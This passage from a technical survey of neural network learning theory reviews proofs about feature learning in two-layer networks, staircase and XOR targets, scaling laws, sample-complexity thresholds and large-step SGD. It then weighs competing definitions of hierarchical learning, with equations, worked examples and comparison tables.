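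Abbe and colleagues prove a narrower result. Their theorem on complete learning covers Gaussian inputs and sums of nested products such as $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4$, in which each term adds at least two variables, so it doesn't cover $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$. The theorem also requires the relevant directions to lie along coordinate axes, and the algorithm trains the hidden weights before the output weights.

Training the layers separately also changes how one stage affects the next. The output weights are tiny during the first phase, so the error hardly shrinks when the hidden units find the first variables. Later stages can build only on the changes to the hidden weights. These weights would also keep growing, so the algorithm has to cap them. In joint training, the output layer fits each new term soon after the hidden units find its variables, which removes that term from the error and stops the growth.

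Their simulations of joint training show clear stages. A network with 300 hidden units and 100 input bits learned a target with four nested terms, containing 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The test error stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned a new group of bits. Learning the first term took roughly $d$ steps, each of the next two took roughly $d^3$, and the last took roughly $d^4$.

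A network can find the right variables and still fit the target poorly. On the three-term staircase with 50 Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network of width 1,000 quickly put weight on the right coordinates but had trouble fitting all the terms. A five-layer residual network, whose layers add their outputs to their inputs, reached a better fit sooner. A two-layer network can easily approximate this target, so the difference must come from training. Abbe and colleagues leave open why depth helps here.

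### When both layers train together

Joint training is harder to analyse because both the hidden weights and the remaining error change throughout. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, used a non-rigorous expansion to predict its stages for a single-index target. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, proved the first two predictions. In this setting, the network learns successive parts of one link function, and there is only one direction to find.

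The inputs are Gaussian, the network is infinitely wide, the dimension tends to infinity, and training uses exact gradients. The output weights learn $1/\varepsilon$ times faster than the hidden weights, for a small $\varepsilon$. Let $\varphi_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the Hermite coefficients of the link and the activation, all positive, and let $s$ be a unit's overlap with the hidden direction. The remaining error at degree $k$ is

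$$r_k=\varphi_k-\sigma_k\,\overline{as^k},$$

where the bar denotes an average over all units. Each unit then follows

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac1\varepsilon\sum_{k\ge0}\sigma_ks^k\,r_k,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=a\,(1-s^2)\sum_{k\ge1}k\,\sigma_ks^{k-1}\,r_k.$$

Every overlap starts at zero, so at first only the constant part $r_0$ drives the output weights. Their average approaches $\varphi_0/\sigma_0$ exponentially at rate $\sigma_0^2/\varepsilon$, so the network learns the constant part in time about $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)/\sigma_0^2$.

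For the linear part, what matters is how each output weight differs from the average. While $r_1$ is still close to $\varphi_1$, these differences follow $da/dt\approx\sigma_1\varphi_1s/\varepsilon$ and $ds/dt\approx\sigma_1\varphi_1a$. Both grow like $e^{\sigma_1\varphi_1t/\sqrt\varepsilon}$, with $s$ about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times as large as $a$. Their product reaches a fixed size when

$$t\approx\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{4\sigma_1\varphi_1}.$$

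With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and the coefficients from the paper's simulations ($\sigma_0=0.4$, $\sigma_1=0.5$ and $\varphi_1=2$), the constant part takes about 0.006 units of time and the linear part about 0.023.

Gerbelot and Mourrat show that dropping the constant and linear parts from the equations once the network has learned them gives the wrong dynamics for the later stages. The earlier paper used this approximation to predict those stages. After the linear stage, the overlaps are of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the quadratic part pushes each output weight with a strength proportional to $s^2$, or about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The remaining error in the constant part can also be of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so neither effect is negligible.

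The learned parts therefore act as constraints. In simulations, a small fraction of units grew strongly towards the quadratic part, while the others readjusted to keep the constant and linear parts in place. Without the learned parts, the simulated weights blew up much too early. Gerbelot and Mourrat proved that a system with these constraints approximates a simplified version of the training equations over times of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, as long as the rescaled weights stay bounded. They haven't proved how long the network takes to finish learning the quadratic part.

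### Many sudden steps, one smooth curve

If every direction produces its own plateau and sudden drop, a target with many directions might be expected to give a jagged loss curve. Yet the loss of large networks often falls smoothly, as a power of the training time or the amount of data, a pattern known as a scaling law. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that the two can be compatible. Their target is a teacher network with Gaussian inputs,

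$$f^*(x)=\sum_{p=1}^P a_p\,\sigma(v_p\cdot x),$$

with orthonormal directions $v_p$, positive weights in decreasing order, and an even activation whose information exponent $k$ is at least 4. The number of directions $P$ may grow like a small power of $d$. One-pass SGD trains both layers of the student together, with each unit's output weight set to the squared length of its hidden vector.

For the activation $h_4$, the squared overlap between a student unit and teacher direction $p$ approximately follows $ds^2/dt=8a_ps^4$ while it is small, so

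$$s(t)^2=\frac{1}{1/s(0)^2-8a_pt}.$$

Suppose $a_p=1$ and the squared overlap starts at $s(0)^2=1/10{,}000$. The denominator reaches zero at $t=1{,}250$. The squared overlap is still only 0.0002 after half of that time, and 0.01 after 99% of it.

When a student unit has turned towards a teacher direction, its length grows quickly until it reproduces that teacher unit's contribution. This removes the contribution from the remaining error, so the gradient no longer pulls other student units towards the same direction. Ren and colleagues call this "automatic deflation". With it, the student can learn $P$ directions using about $P$ units, up to a logarithmic factor, and a number of examples proportional to $d^{k-1}$ times a polynomial in $P$ and $1/a_P$. An earlier analysis of the same targets, in which the hidden layer was trained without subtracting what the network had already learned, could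 require roughly $P^{1/a_P}$ units.

To see how the steps add up, let $a_p$ be proportional to $1/p$. If all the starting overlaps are similar, the student learns direction $p$ at a time proportional to $p$. The directions it hasn't learned by then leave an error proportional to

$$\sum_{q>p}\frac1{q^2}\approx\frac1p.$$

The loss therefore falls like $1/t$, even though the network learns each direction suddenly. For weights proportional to $p^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1/2$, it falls like $t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$ until the student runs out of units. In a simulation with 1,024 teacher units, 2,048 input dimensions and exact gradients, the trade-off between loss and computation roughly matched the prediction.

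Learning one direction removes its contribution to the error, but the student still has to learn each remaining direction from its small initial overlap with that direction, so the directions don't form a staircase.

### Finding every direction at the same time

For many polynomial multi-index targets, stages aren't necessary at all. Zhang and colleagues reach their near-optimal cost, close to $d$ examples, by finding all the directions in parallel. Near the start, each gradient step approximately multiplies every hidden vector by the same matrix, an estimate of

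$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell'(0,y)\,xx^\top\big],$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. Repeated multiplication strengthens the directions with large eigenvalues, which are the relevant ones, and suppresses the noise.

Training must run long enough for the noise to fade but stop before every hidden unit points the same way. Suppose there are two relevant directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, the noise has eigenvalues of 0.1, and $d=10{,}000$. A random hidden vector starts with a noise part about 100 times as long as its component along the weaker direction. This ratio falls to 20 after one step and 0.03 after five. After five steps, the weaker component is 32 times smaller than the stronger one, and after 20 it is about a million times smaller. In the proof, the required number of steps grows with $d$, so a fixed number of large steps isn't enough.

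The method works only if the matrix has full rank on the relevant directions. It doesn't for the staircase $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ on Gaussian inputs with the squared loss, where $\ell'(0,y)=-y$. Only the term $x_1x_2$ contributes to the matrix, so the matrix contains no information about $x_3$. A different loss transforms the labels and can reveal more directions. Zhang and colleagues expect some common loss to work for most targets, but they exclude "generative staircases", in which some directions stay hidden under every transformation of the labels until the learner has found others. They don't know whether their result extends to these targets.

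## How much of ordinary training do the proofs cover?

The best guarantees for two-layer networks need close to the smallest possible number of examples, but most apply to training procedures that people don't use. In practice, people usually train all the layers at once, go through the same examples many times, and don't stop halfway to redraw the biases. The table compares one theorem from each main family on these points. The last row covers *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2024), which analyses ordinary minibatch SGD for one simple target.

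| Theorem | Inputs | Target | Width | Layers trained | Examples | Changes to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted network: Zhong and colleagues | Gaussian | Teacher with independent hidden vectors | Same as the teacher | Hidden only | Fresh | Tensor method finds the starting weights and output signs |
| Lazy training: Du and colleagues | Any, if no two are parallel | Any bounded labels | Order $n^6$ | Hidden only | Reused | Output weights fixed |
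| One large step: Damian and colleagues | Gaussian | Polynomial in $r$ directions, with full-rank $H$ | About $r^p$ | Hidden, then output | Same set for both layers | Linear part taken out of the labels; old weights cancelled; biases redrawn |
| One direction: Ben Arous and colleagues | Gaussian | Single-index, known link | One unit | Hidden only | Fresh | Weights rescaled after every step |
| Staircases: Abbe and colleagues | Random bits | Merged staircase | Large (mean-field scaling) | Hidden, then output | Fresh | Polynomial activation of very high degree |
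| Two steps: Moniri and Hassani | Gaussian | Sum of functions of separate directions | Proportional to $d$ | Hidden only | Fresh or reused | Loss measures only correlation |
| Directions in parallel: Zhang and colleagues | Gaussian | Polynomial in a few directions | Below any power of $d$ | Hidden, then output | A separate set for each layer | Tiny paired start; biases redrawn |
| XOR: Glasgow | Random bits | Product of two bits | From a power of $\log d$ to a power of $d$ | Both together | Fresh | None |

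A few other proofs cover training both layers together, but with restrictions. Ren and colleagues tie each output weight to the length of the unit's hidden vector, while Gerbelot and Mourrat assume exact gradients and infinite width.

### Ordinary SGD on the XOR problem

Glasgow's inputs are $d$ random bits equal to $\pm1$, and the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits, $-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when they differ. Kernel methods and the two-stage method with a single large step both need about $d^2$ examples to learn this function.

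Glasgow proved that a ReLU network can learn it from $d$ times a power of $\log d$ examples, which is close to the minimum for any algorithm that treats all directions alike. Each step uses a fresh batch of slightly more than $d$ examples, and a power of $\log d$ steps is enough. Training uses the logistic loss, a standard choice for classification. The average loss on new inputs tends to zero as $d$ grows, though the bound shrinks only like a power of $1/\log d$.

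The proof divides training into two phases. At first the network's output is close to zero, so the derivative of the loss is about $-y$ on every example and the units hardly affect one another. Take a unit with hidden vector $w$ and output weight $a$, and write $z$ for the part of the input made up of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Flipping both of these bits reverses $z$ but leaves the label unchanged. In the two relevant coordinates, the gradients from such a pair of inputs cancel unless the flip switches the unit on or off. This happens with probability about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,|w\cdot z|/|w|$, and averaging over all inputs gives

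$$\frac{dw_{\text{sig}}}{dt}\approx\frac{|a|}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,|w|}\,w_{\text{sig}}.$$

Here $w_{\text{sig}}$ is the useful part of $w$. If $a$ is positive, it is the part along $(1,-1)$, where the label is $+1$, and if $a$ is negative, it is the part along $(1,1)$.

The starting weights satisfy $|a|=|w|$, and the two stay close during this phase, so the useful part grows like $e^{t/\sqrt{2\pi}}$. It starts at about $1/\sqrt d$ of the unit's length. For $d=10{,}000$, it has to grow about a hundredfold, which takes roughly 11.5 units of time. The estimate becomes inaccurate near the end, when the useful part is no longer small, and much of the full proof deals with this. By the end of the phase, each of the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ has at least a tenth of the units pointing clearly towards it.

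In the second phase these units dominate the output, so the irrelevant bits hardly matter. A larger output weight now makes a unit's hidden vector grow faster, and a longer hidden vector makes the output weight grow faster, so the units aligned with the signal grow exponentially and outgrow the others. The combination that the network classifies least confidently has the largest loss derivative, so its units grow fastest and the network's confidence evens out across the four combinations.

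This phase depends on training both layers. If the output weights were fixed, the useful units would grow only linearly, and the other units might grow just as fast. Glasgow's argument would then fail, although training might still work.

The theorem covers only one target, which depends on two input bits. For other targets, results for the unmodified algorithm are weaker. Glasgow cites *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent*, whose result requires slightly more than $d^3$ examples for a degree-4 target with one hidden direction.

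### How many examples per input dimension?

A bound of "about $d$ examples" leaves out a constant, and in practice it matters whether that constant is 1 or 100. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate it for gradient descent that reuses the whole training set at every step. The constant is the value of $\delta=n/d$ at which the network starts to find the hidden directions, as $n$ and $d$ grow with their ratio fixed.

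Some directions are easy, and a few gradient steps can find them at any fixed ratio. A direction is hard if knowing the label and the input's components along the other relevant directions doesn't change the expected component along it. For example, if the target is $h(z_1,z_2)$ and swapping $z_1$ and $z_2$ never changes the label, then $z_1+z_2$ is usually easy but $z_1-z_2$ is hard. Montanari and Wang proved that no fixed number of steps finds a hard direction when $d$ is large.

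What happens next depends on the curvature of the training loss. For a single unit, the Hessian of this loss has the form

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,x_ix_i^\top,$$

where $g_i$ depends on the label $y_i$ and the unit's current response to $x_i$. Above a threshold value of $\delta$, this matrix has a negative eigenvalue separated from the rest, and its eigenvector has a clear component along the hard direction. Moving the weights along that eigenvector lowers the loss, so training can now find the direction. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors contains this information.

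Gradient descent therefore behaves like a spectral method, an algorithm that estimates the direction from an eigenvector of a weighted average of $x_ix_i^\top$. A good spectral method uses weights $g_i$ that make the direction as easy to detect as possible. In a network, the activation, loss, step size and initial parameters determine the $g_i$, which are usually not the best choice.

For the target $y=z^2$, a single unit needs more examples than the best spectral method. The spectral method needs just over 0.5 examples per input dimension, and no method works below that ratio. The predicted threshold for a single unit is about 6.0 examples per dimension with the GELU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and about 3.6 with an activation that is quadratic near zero and then levels off.

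In simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions, the success rate jumped from near zero to near one around both predicted values. Starting the GELU unit from the spectral method's estimate instead of random weights cut its threshold to about a fifth. Networks with five GELU units had a threshold of around 3.5, but nobody knows whether it keeps falling as networks get wider.

The threshold also rises during training. For the GELU unit, it is about 4.35 at random initialization and 5.85 after ten steps. During these steps the unit partly overfits the training set without learning anything about the direction. This explains a form of "grokking", in which the test loss falls long after the training loss. In runs with 5,000 dimensions, the unit learned nothing at $\delta=5$, but found the direction after about 300 steps at $\delta=10$ and about 100 steps at $\delta=15$. At $\delta=50$ it learned quickly,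 with almost no gap between training and test loss.

Montanari and Wang's theorems describe the Hessian after any fixed number of steps. Escaping along the negative eigenvector takes about $\log d$ steps, but Montanari and Wang haven't proved that gradient descent escapes this way. The theory also assumes Gaussian inputs and fixed output weights, and it covers either a single unit or very wide networks.

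### Inputs with structure

Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. This can make learning easier or harder, depending on how the high-variance directions relate to the target and whether the algorithm accounts for the uneven variance. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies Gaussian inputs whose variance is $1+\kappa$ times as large in one direction as in all the others.

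Suppose this is also the direction that determines the label. It should then be easier to find, but ordinary methods can fail completely. Take a ReLU unit whose hidden vector $w$ always has length 1, and let $m$ be its overlap with the target direction. If the inputs are scaled so that the largest variance is 1, half of the unit's average squared output is

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{1+\kappa m^2}{1+\kappa}.$$

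This part of the squared loss increases with $m$, so it pushes $w$ away from the target. With equal variances ($\kappa=0$) it would be constant. For $\kappa=10$, $d=10{,}000$ and the link $-h_4$, the push at a typical starting overlap of 0.01 is about 0.0045, while the pull towards the target is about 0.00001. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that if the link has information exponent $k$ above 2, and $\kappa$ is at least a constant and at most of order $d^{(k-2)/(k-1)}$, the overlap stays at about $1/\sqrt d$ forever, even with exact gradients.

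The remedy is to rescale each unit so that $w\cdot x$, rather than $w$, has a fixed size on average. This resembles batch normalisation, which is common in practice. Rescaling removes the push, and a large variance in the target direction now gives the unit a larger effective overlap at the start. Preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the input covariance, helps further. For a link with information exponent 4, the following numbers of examples are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms.

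| Extra variance $\kappa$ | Direction of the extra variance | With rescaling | With preconditioning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $d^4$ | $d^4$ |
| $d^{0.25}$ | Random | $d^{4.5}$ | $d^4$ |
| $d^{0.5}$ | Same as the target | $d^{3.5}$ | $d^{2.5}$ |
| $d^{0.9}$ | Same as the target | $d^{3.1}$ | $d^{1.3}$ |

These are upper bounds, so the second row doesn't prove that irrelevant variance makes learning harder. The method also has to estimate the covariance, and for ReLUs the proof needs about $n^2$ unlabelled inputs to do so.

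Inputs can also contain many noisy copies of the same information. The handwritten digits in MNIST, for example, have an estimated intrinsic dimension of around 15, although each image has 784 pixels. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* models this with a fixed number $N$ of hidden bits, each influencing its own cluster of observed features. The label can be any function of the hidden bits, including their parity.

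Suppose each of 1,000 features copies the same hidden bit but flips it 30% of the time. The sum of these features averages $\pm400$, depending on the bit, with a standard deviation of only 29, so a unit with equal weights on them recovers the bit almost perfectly. Training can find such units easily because even units with random weights respond clearly to every hidden bit. Flipping one hidden bit changes a constant fraction of the $d$ features, which changes the response of a random unit with weights of size $1/\sqrt d$ by a constant amount. If the relevant bit were instead a single input coordinate, flipping it would change the response by only about $1/\sqrt d$.

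When the copies are this informative, the number of examples needed grows only like a power of $\log d$. This structure makes learning far easier, even for targets that are hard to learn when every input bit is independent. But the algorithm takes a single step on the hidden layer before training the output layer, and the proof requires a polynomial activation of degree at least $2^N$ for $N$ hidden bits, or 32 for five bits.

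Zhang and colleagues conjecture that their near-optimal result still holds for less structured, non-Gaussian inputs. If a hidden direction spreads its weight over many coordinates, the input's component along it is a sum of many small terms and should be roughly Gaussian anyway.

### Large steps

Many of the proofs assume small or carefully chosen steps. The classical guarantee that full-batch gradient descent lowers the loss at every step requires a step size below 2 divided by the largest curvature. People often use larger steps, and the loss then fluctuates but still falls over time.

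Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability*, proved that SGD on a two-layer classifier converges with any step size $\eta$ and any batch size. Within $T$ steps, the expected training loss at the best step is at most about

$$\frac{A+2\eta^2(1+1/b)^2}{\tilde\gamma^2\,\eta\,T},$$

where $b$ is the batch size, $\tilde\gamma$ measures how well separated the classes are, and $A$ depends on the number of classes, the activation and the starting weights, and grows slowly with $T$. The bound falls roughly like $1/T$ for every $\eta$, but for very large steps it gets worse in proportion to $\eta$.

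SGD recovers from its jumps because both the curvature and the minibatch noise shrink as this loss falls. A noisy batch can push the weights out of the region where the loss decreases on average, but they return within a bounded number of steps, and this happens less often over time. In an experiment on MNIST, the loss of a two-layer network spiked early and then fell at about the predicted rate. It fell faster with larger steps.

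The assumptions are strong, however. A linear classifier must separate the training data with some margin $\gamma$, and the slope of the activation must always be above $1/(1+\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.1$, that means a slope between 0.91 and 1, so the activation is nearly a straight line. A ReLU doesn't meet this condition because its slope is zero for negative inputs. The output weights are fixed, and the theorem doesn't bound the error on new data. Emmanouilidis and colleagues therefore show that large steps needn't prevent convergence, but not that a network trained this way learns useful features.

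### Which assumptions remain

None of the theorems compared here proves that unmodified SGD learns features that predict well on new data when it trains both layers together on structured inputs and reuses examples. Glasgow's proof requires fresh examples and inputs made of independent bits. The results on structured inputs apply to networks whose layers are trained separately, and the large-step theorem doesn't cover test error. Shi and colleagues train both layers and allow several kinds of input, but their guarantee relies on features from the first gradient steps.

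Montanari and Wang do allow reused examples, but their proof relies on special properties of Gaussian inputs. They list other input distributions, networks with a few units and longer training as open problems.

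## Why would training one layer not count as hierarchical learning?

In most of the theorems so far, gradient descent learns one layer of features, and an output layer adds them up. In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) cite about twenty papers on learning two-layer networks and point out that many either study a two-layer network or train only one layer of a deeper one. They conclude, "Hence, the learning process is not hierarchical."

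Allen-Zhu and Li don't dispute the theorems, and they credit this work with explaining a good deal about how networks learn. But they want to know how the hundredth layer of an image classifier comes to compute something useful, and they object that this work addresses an easier question. Later theorems showed that two-layer networks can beat kernel methods by a wide margin, but that doesn't resolve the objection, because Allen-Zhu and Li also count two-layer networks as non-hierarchical learners.

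### The definition

The 2023 conference version of *Backward Feature Correction*, by Allen-Zhu and Li, quotes two books to explain hierarchical learning. In the first, from 2009, Yoshua Bengio wrote that deep learning aims to learn hierarchies whose higher-level features are "formed by the composition of lower level features". The second, a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville, describes a computer that learns complicated concepts "by building them out of simpler ones". Allen-Zhu and Li summarize the idea, which they also credit to Bengio, as "each layer learns a combination of previous learned layers". Training must therefore produce both the lower features and the way the higher layer combines them.

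They add a condition about cost: breaking the target into simpler functions must reduce the number of examples or the time that learning takes. To see how it could, take $d$ random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target

$$y=x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

With $u=x_1x_2$ and $v=x_3x_4$, the function $x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ is $u+v+uv$. A learner that looks for the last term directly has to test every group of four bits, which is about 41 billion groups for $d=1{,}000$. A learner that works in stages can first test the 499,500 pairs. Only two of them, $u$ and $v$, are correlated with the label, so it keeps those, and the remaining term is the product of two features it already has.

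Bengio's sentence doesn't require that a shallower network be less efficient at representing the same function, but without this condition, training a deep linear network would count as hierarchical learning. A deep linear network has several layers and no activation functions. Each layer learns to combine what the layers below have learned, but the whole network computes a linear function of the input, which a single layer could represent just as well.

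A weakness of this condition is that it doesn't specify which algorithms the learner must be more efficient than. For their own class of targets, Allen-Zhu and Li prove lower bounds for kernel methods and a few other learners. For all other algorithms, they report only that they know of none that does as well. A new algorithm could therefore change whether a network's learning counts as hierarchical, without any change to the network.

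*Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, proved that SGD can learn some three-layer target networks in polynomial time. Allen-Zhu and Li later called this process "still not truly hierarchical", because a suitably constrained linear regression can learn the same targets from features that the random starting weights fix in advance. That is a good reason to doubt that the theorem demonstrates an advantage of hierarchical learning. But it doesn't prove that the network works like the regression, since two methods can reach the same function in different ways.

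### The argument

Allen-Zhu and Li give their conclusion in a single sentence. Spelled out, the argument has three premises.

1. Learning is hierarchical when layers build their features from features that lower layers have learned, and when doing so lowers the cost in examples or time.
2. In a two-layer network, every learned feature is one nonlinear unit applied to the raw input, and the output layer only adds these features together.
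3. In a deeper network with one trained layer, all the other features are fixed in advance.

If all three are true, a proof about either kind of network can't show hierarchical learning. The proof may still be correct, and the network may still learn its target from very few examples.

### What a hidden unit receives

The premise about two-layer networks is true by construction, because every hidden unit takes only the raw inputs. But it is easy to confuse with a claim about which functions such a network can compute. Let $s=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4$ for four $\pm1$ bits. Then, with ReLUs,

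$$x_1x_2x_3x_4=1-\sigma(s+4)+2\sigma(s+2)-2\sigma(s)+2\sigma(s-2).$$

Four hidden units and a constant are therefore enough to compute the product exactly.

A three-layer network can compute it in two steps, using the formula

$$x_1x_2=\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(-x_1-x_2)-1.$$

The three-layer network's first hidden layer supplies $u=x_1x_2$ and $v=x_3x_4$, and its second hidden layer applies the same formula to $u$ and $v$. The two networks compute the same function, but only the three-layer network has hidden units that receive $x_1x_2$ as part of their input.

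Networks of depth two can also express most targets in the theoretical literature on hierarchical learning. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) reviews the hierarchical models that earlier papers had proved learnable by gradient-based training of neural networks. He notes that depth two is enough to express all of them except one, which is built by composing permutations. If greater depth helps with the others, it must do so by making them easier to learn, since it isn't needed to represent them.

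Allen-Zhu and Li count a layer as a linear map followed by an activation, which excludes a linear output layer. Without this convention, their short definition, read literally, would cover any two-layer network that trains both its layers, because the output layer also learns a combination of learned features.

Excluding the output layer is partly a convention, since a classifier usually passes its output through an S-shaped function to get a probability, which is a nonlinear function of learned features. A better reason to exclude it is that nothing else in the network uses its result. With one hidden layer, no learned feature is used to build another layer of features, and that is the step that needs explaining in a network with a hundred layers.

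A second objection is that when both layers train together, the output layer affects what the hidden layer learns, through each unit's output weight and the network's current error. The effect can be large. In Gerbelot and Mourrat's model, where the output weights train $1/\varepsilon$ times faster than the hidden weights, typical output weights reach order $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ by the time the network has learned the linear part of the link function. For $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, that is about 10. A unit with an output weight of 10 turns towards the hidden direction ten times as fast as one with the same overlap and an output weight of 1.

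This influence determines how quickly each unit turns and whether it turns towards or away from a direction, but it doesn't give any hidden unit a learned feature to build on.

### When the other layers are frozen

When only one layer of a deeper network is trained, no layer learns to combine what another has learned. If the frozen layers are below the trained layer and compute some function $h(x)$, the trained units compute $\sigma(w_i\cdot h(x)+b_i)$, so the network is a two-layer network with $h(x)$ in place of $x$. If the frozen layers are above the trained layer, they do combine learned features, but with weights that were fixed before training began.

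This assumes that nobody trained the frozen layers earlier. Suppose someone trains a network on a million photographs, freezes every layer except one, and trains that layer on X-rays. The second run trains only one layer, but that layer may build on features learned in the first run, so the two runs together could be hierarchical learning. The assumption holds in the theorems about random features and kernels because the frozen weights there are random.

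### Other meanings of "hierarchical"

Many authors use "hierarchical" to describe the order in which a network learns. Gerbelot and Mourrat use it to mean that the network learns functions of increasing complexity on different timescales, with plateaus in the error between them. Their network has one hidden layer and only has to learn one direction. A two-layer network can therefore learn hierarchically in this sense, and the argument about layers doesn't apply.

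This definition is too broad because it also covers learners that never change their features. Ghorbani and colleagues calculated that a kernel's eigenvalues on a high-dimensional sphere are about $d$ times smaller for quadratic polynomials than for linear ones, so gradient descent takes about $d$ times as long to learn the quadratic part of a target as the linear part. With $d=1{,}000$, the loss would fall, stay flat for a long time and then fall again. This learner clearly learns simple parts first, even though its features stay as they were at the start.

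In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) start from the target function instead. They call a function hierarchical if it is a composition of a sequence of simpler functions, and they call learning hierarchical if it "efficiently exploits this compositional structure". They offer this definition as a heuristic, and it doesn't mention layers, although the networks they study are deep.

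The requirement of efficiency excludes kernel methods on a target like $u+v+uv$, where $u=x_1x_2$ and $v=x_3x_4$, since any linear method needs on the order of $d^4$ examples to learn it, but it may not exclude two-layer networks. The terms $u$ and $v$ each add two new variables, and $uv$ adds none, so the leap is 2. If Abbe and colleagues' conjecture about leaps is right, then for almost all coefficients on these three terms, one-pass SGD on a two-layer network needs only about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The network would use the target's structure very efficiently, although none of its hidden units receives $u$ or $v$ as input.

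A network with only one layer of features can learn some targets from few samples because of the targets' structure, so low sample complexity is weak evidence that layers are building on one another.

A compositional target also does not guarantee that any network can exploit its structure. The product $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ equals $uv$, where $u = x_1x_2$ and $v = x_3x_4$, but neither $u$ nor $v$ is correlated with it, so a learner that starts by looking for pairs correlated with the target finds none. For this reason, Ren and colleagues include correlation between the output and its lower-level parts among their conditions under which deep networks can learn a hierarchical target layer by layer.

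All three definitions describe something real and are reasonable to use, but Allen-Zhu and Li's is the most useful for understanding what depth contributes, because it is the only one that requires one layer to use what another has learned. A proof of "hierarchical learning" in a two-layer network establishes something about the order of learning or about the target, but it doesn't explain why people train networks with many layers.

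### Five hard cases

The definitions give different answers for several kinds of training that appear in the literature.

| Case | Layers combine learned features, at lower cost | Simpler parts first | Efficiently exploits a compositional target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | No | Often | No |
| Tangent kernel of a deep network | No | Often | Only structure already built into the architecture |
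| Two-layer network on a staircase target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three-layer network with a frozen random first layer | No, but a close call | Depends on the target | Depends on the target |
| Layers trained in turn | Yes, if this lowers the cost | Usually | Yes, when it succeeds |

**Kernels from deep networks.** The kernel of a deep network looks hierarchical, because its formula applies the same operation once for each layer. Consider a wide network with random ReLU layers. If two inputs lie at an angle $\theta$, the cosine of the angle between their outputs after one layer is close to

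$$\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

The cosine between two perpendicular inputs is 0. It rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output, but these numbers don't depend on the labels.

Allen-Zhu and Li make the same point about kernels of this kind, called compositional kernels, and about the tangent kernel. The random starting weights, not training, determine how such a kernel combines features from one layer to the next. A learner that uses the kernel therefore isn't learning hierarchically, even though the kernel is defined hierarchically.

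They also compared trained deep networks with the best kernel results available at the time, using two standard sets of small images.

| Learner | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep residual network with ReLUs | 96.59% | 81.43% |
| The same network with quadratic activations | 95.08% | 75.65% |
| Compositional kernel | 89.8% | 68.2% |
| Tangent kernel | 81.40% | not reported |

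The gap is large, and the kernel methods also took about 1,000 hours of GPU time, compared with three or four for the trained networks. This is good evidence that learning features helps on images. It's weaker evidence that learning them hierarchically helps, because the comparison doesn't include a network that learns only one layer of features. Some of the gap might come from the kind of feature learning that two-layer networks can do.

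A three-layer network whose first layer stays random is harder to classify as hierarchical learning or not. Let $h(x)$ be the output of that layer. With somewhat more than $d^2$ random units, a weighted sum $w\cdot h(x)$ can approximate any quadratic function of the input, including $x_1x_2$. A unit in the second hidden layer can therefore learn weights that make its input nearly equal to $x_1x_2$ and apply its activation to the result, which no unit in a two-layer network on the raw inputs can do.

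In the everyday sense, such a network has learned a composition, because it has learned a quadratic function and then a function of it. It still doesn't count as hierarchical learning under Allen-Zhu and Li's definition, because it has only one layer of learned features and the layer below is random rather than learned from the data. Their definition therefore depends on how one divides a network into layers. If one treated the random layer and the weighted sum above it as a single layer that learns quadratic functions, the same network would have learned features at one level and a combination of them at the next.

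### One trained layer, or one layer at a time

Training only one layer leaves the network with a single layer of learned features. This differs from training the layers one at a time, where every layer may learn something and each layer after the first has learned features to work with.

For the target $u+v+uv$, training in turn could go like this. The first stage trains the lowest hidden layer until a weighted sum of its units can produce $u$ and $v$, and then freezes it. The second stage trains the next layer, which can get $u$ and $v$ from the units below and only has to learn

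$$uv=\sigma(u+v)+\sigma(-u-v)-1.$$

The second stage trains one layer on top of fixed features, as a random-features method does, but those features come from earlier training on the same labels.

Daniely's algorithm is a more extreme example. He trains a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input. The inner weights of every block are random and never change. The outer weights start at zero, so an untrained block outputs its input unchanged. The algorithm trains the outer weights one block at a time, in order, and each step is a convex problem.

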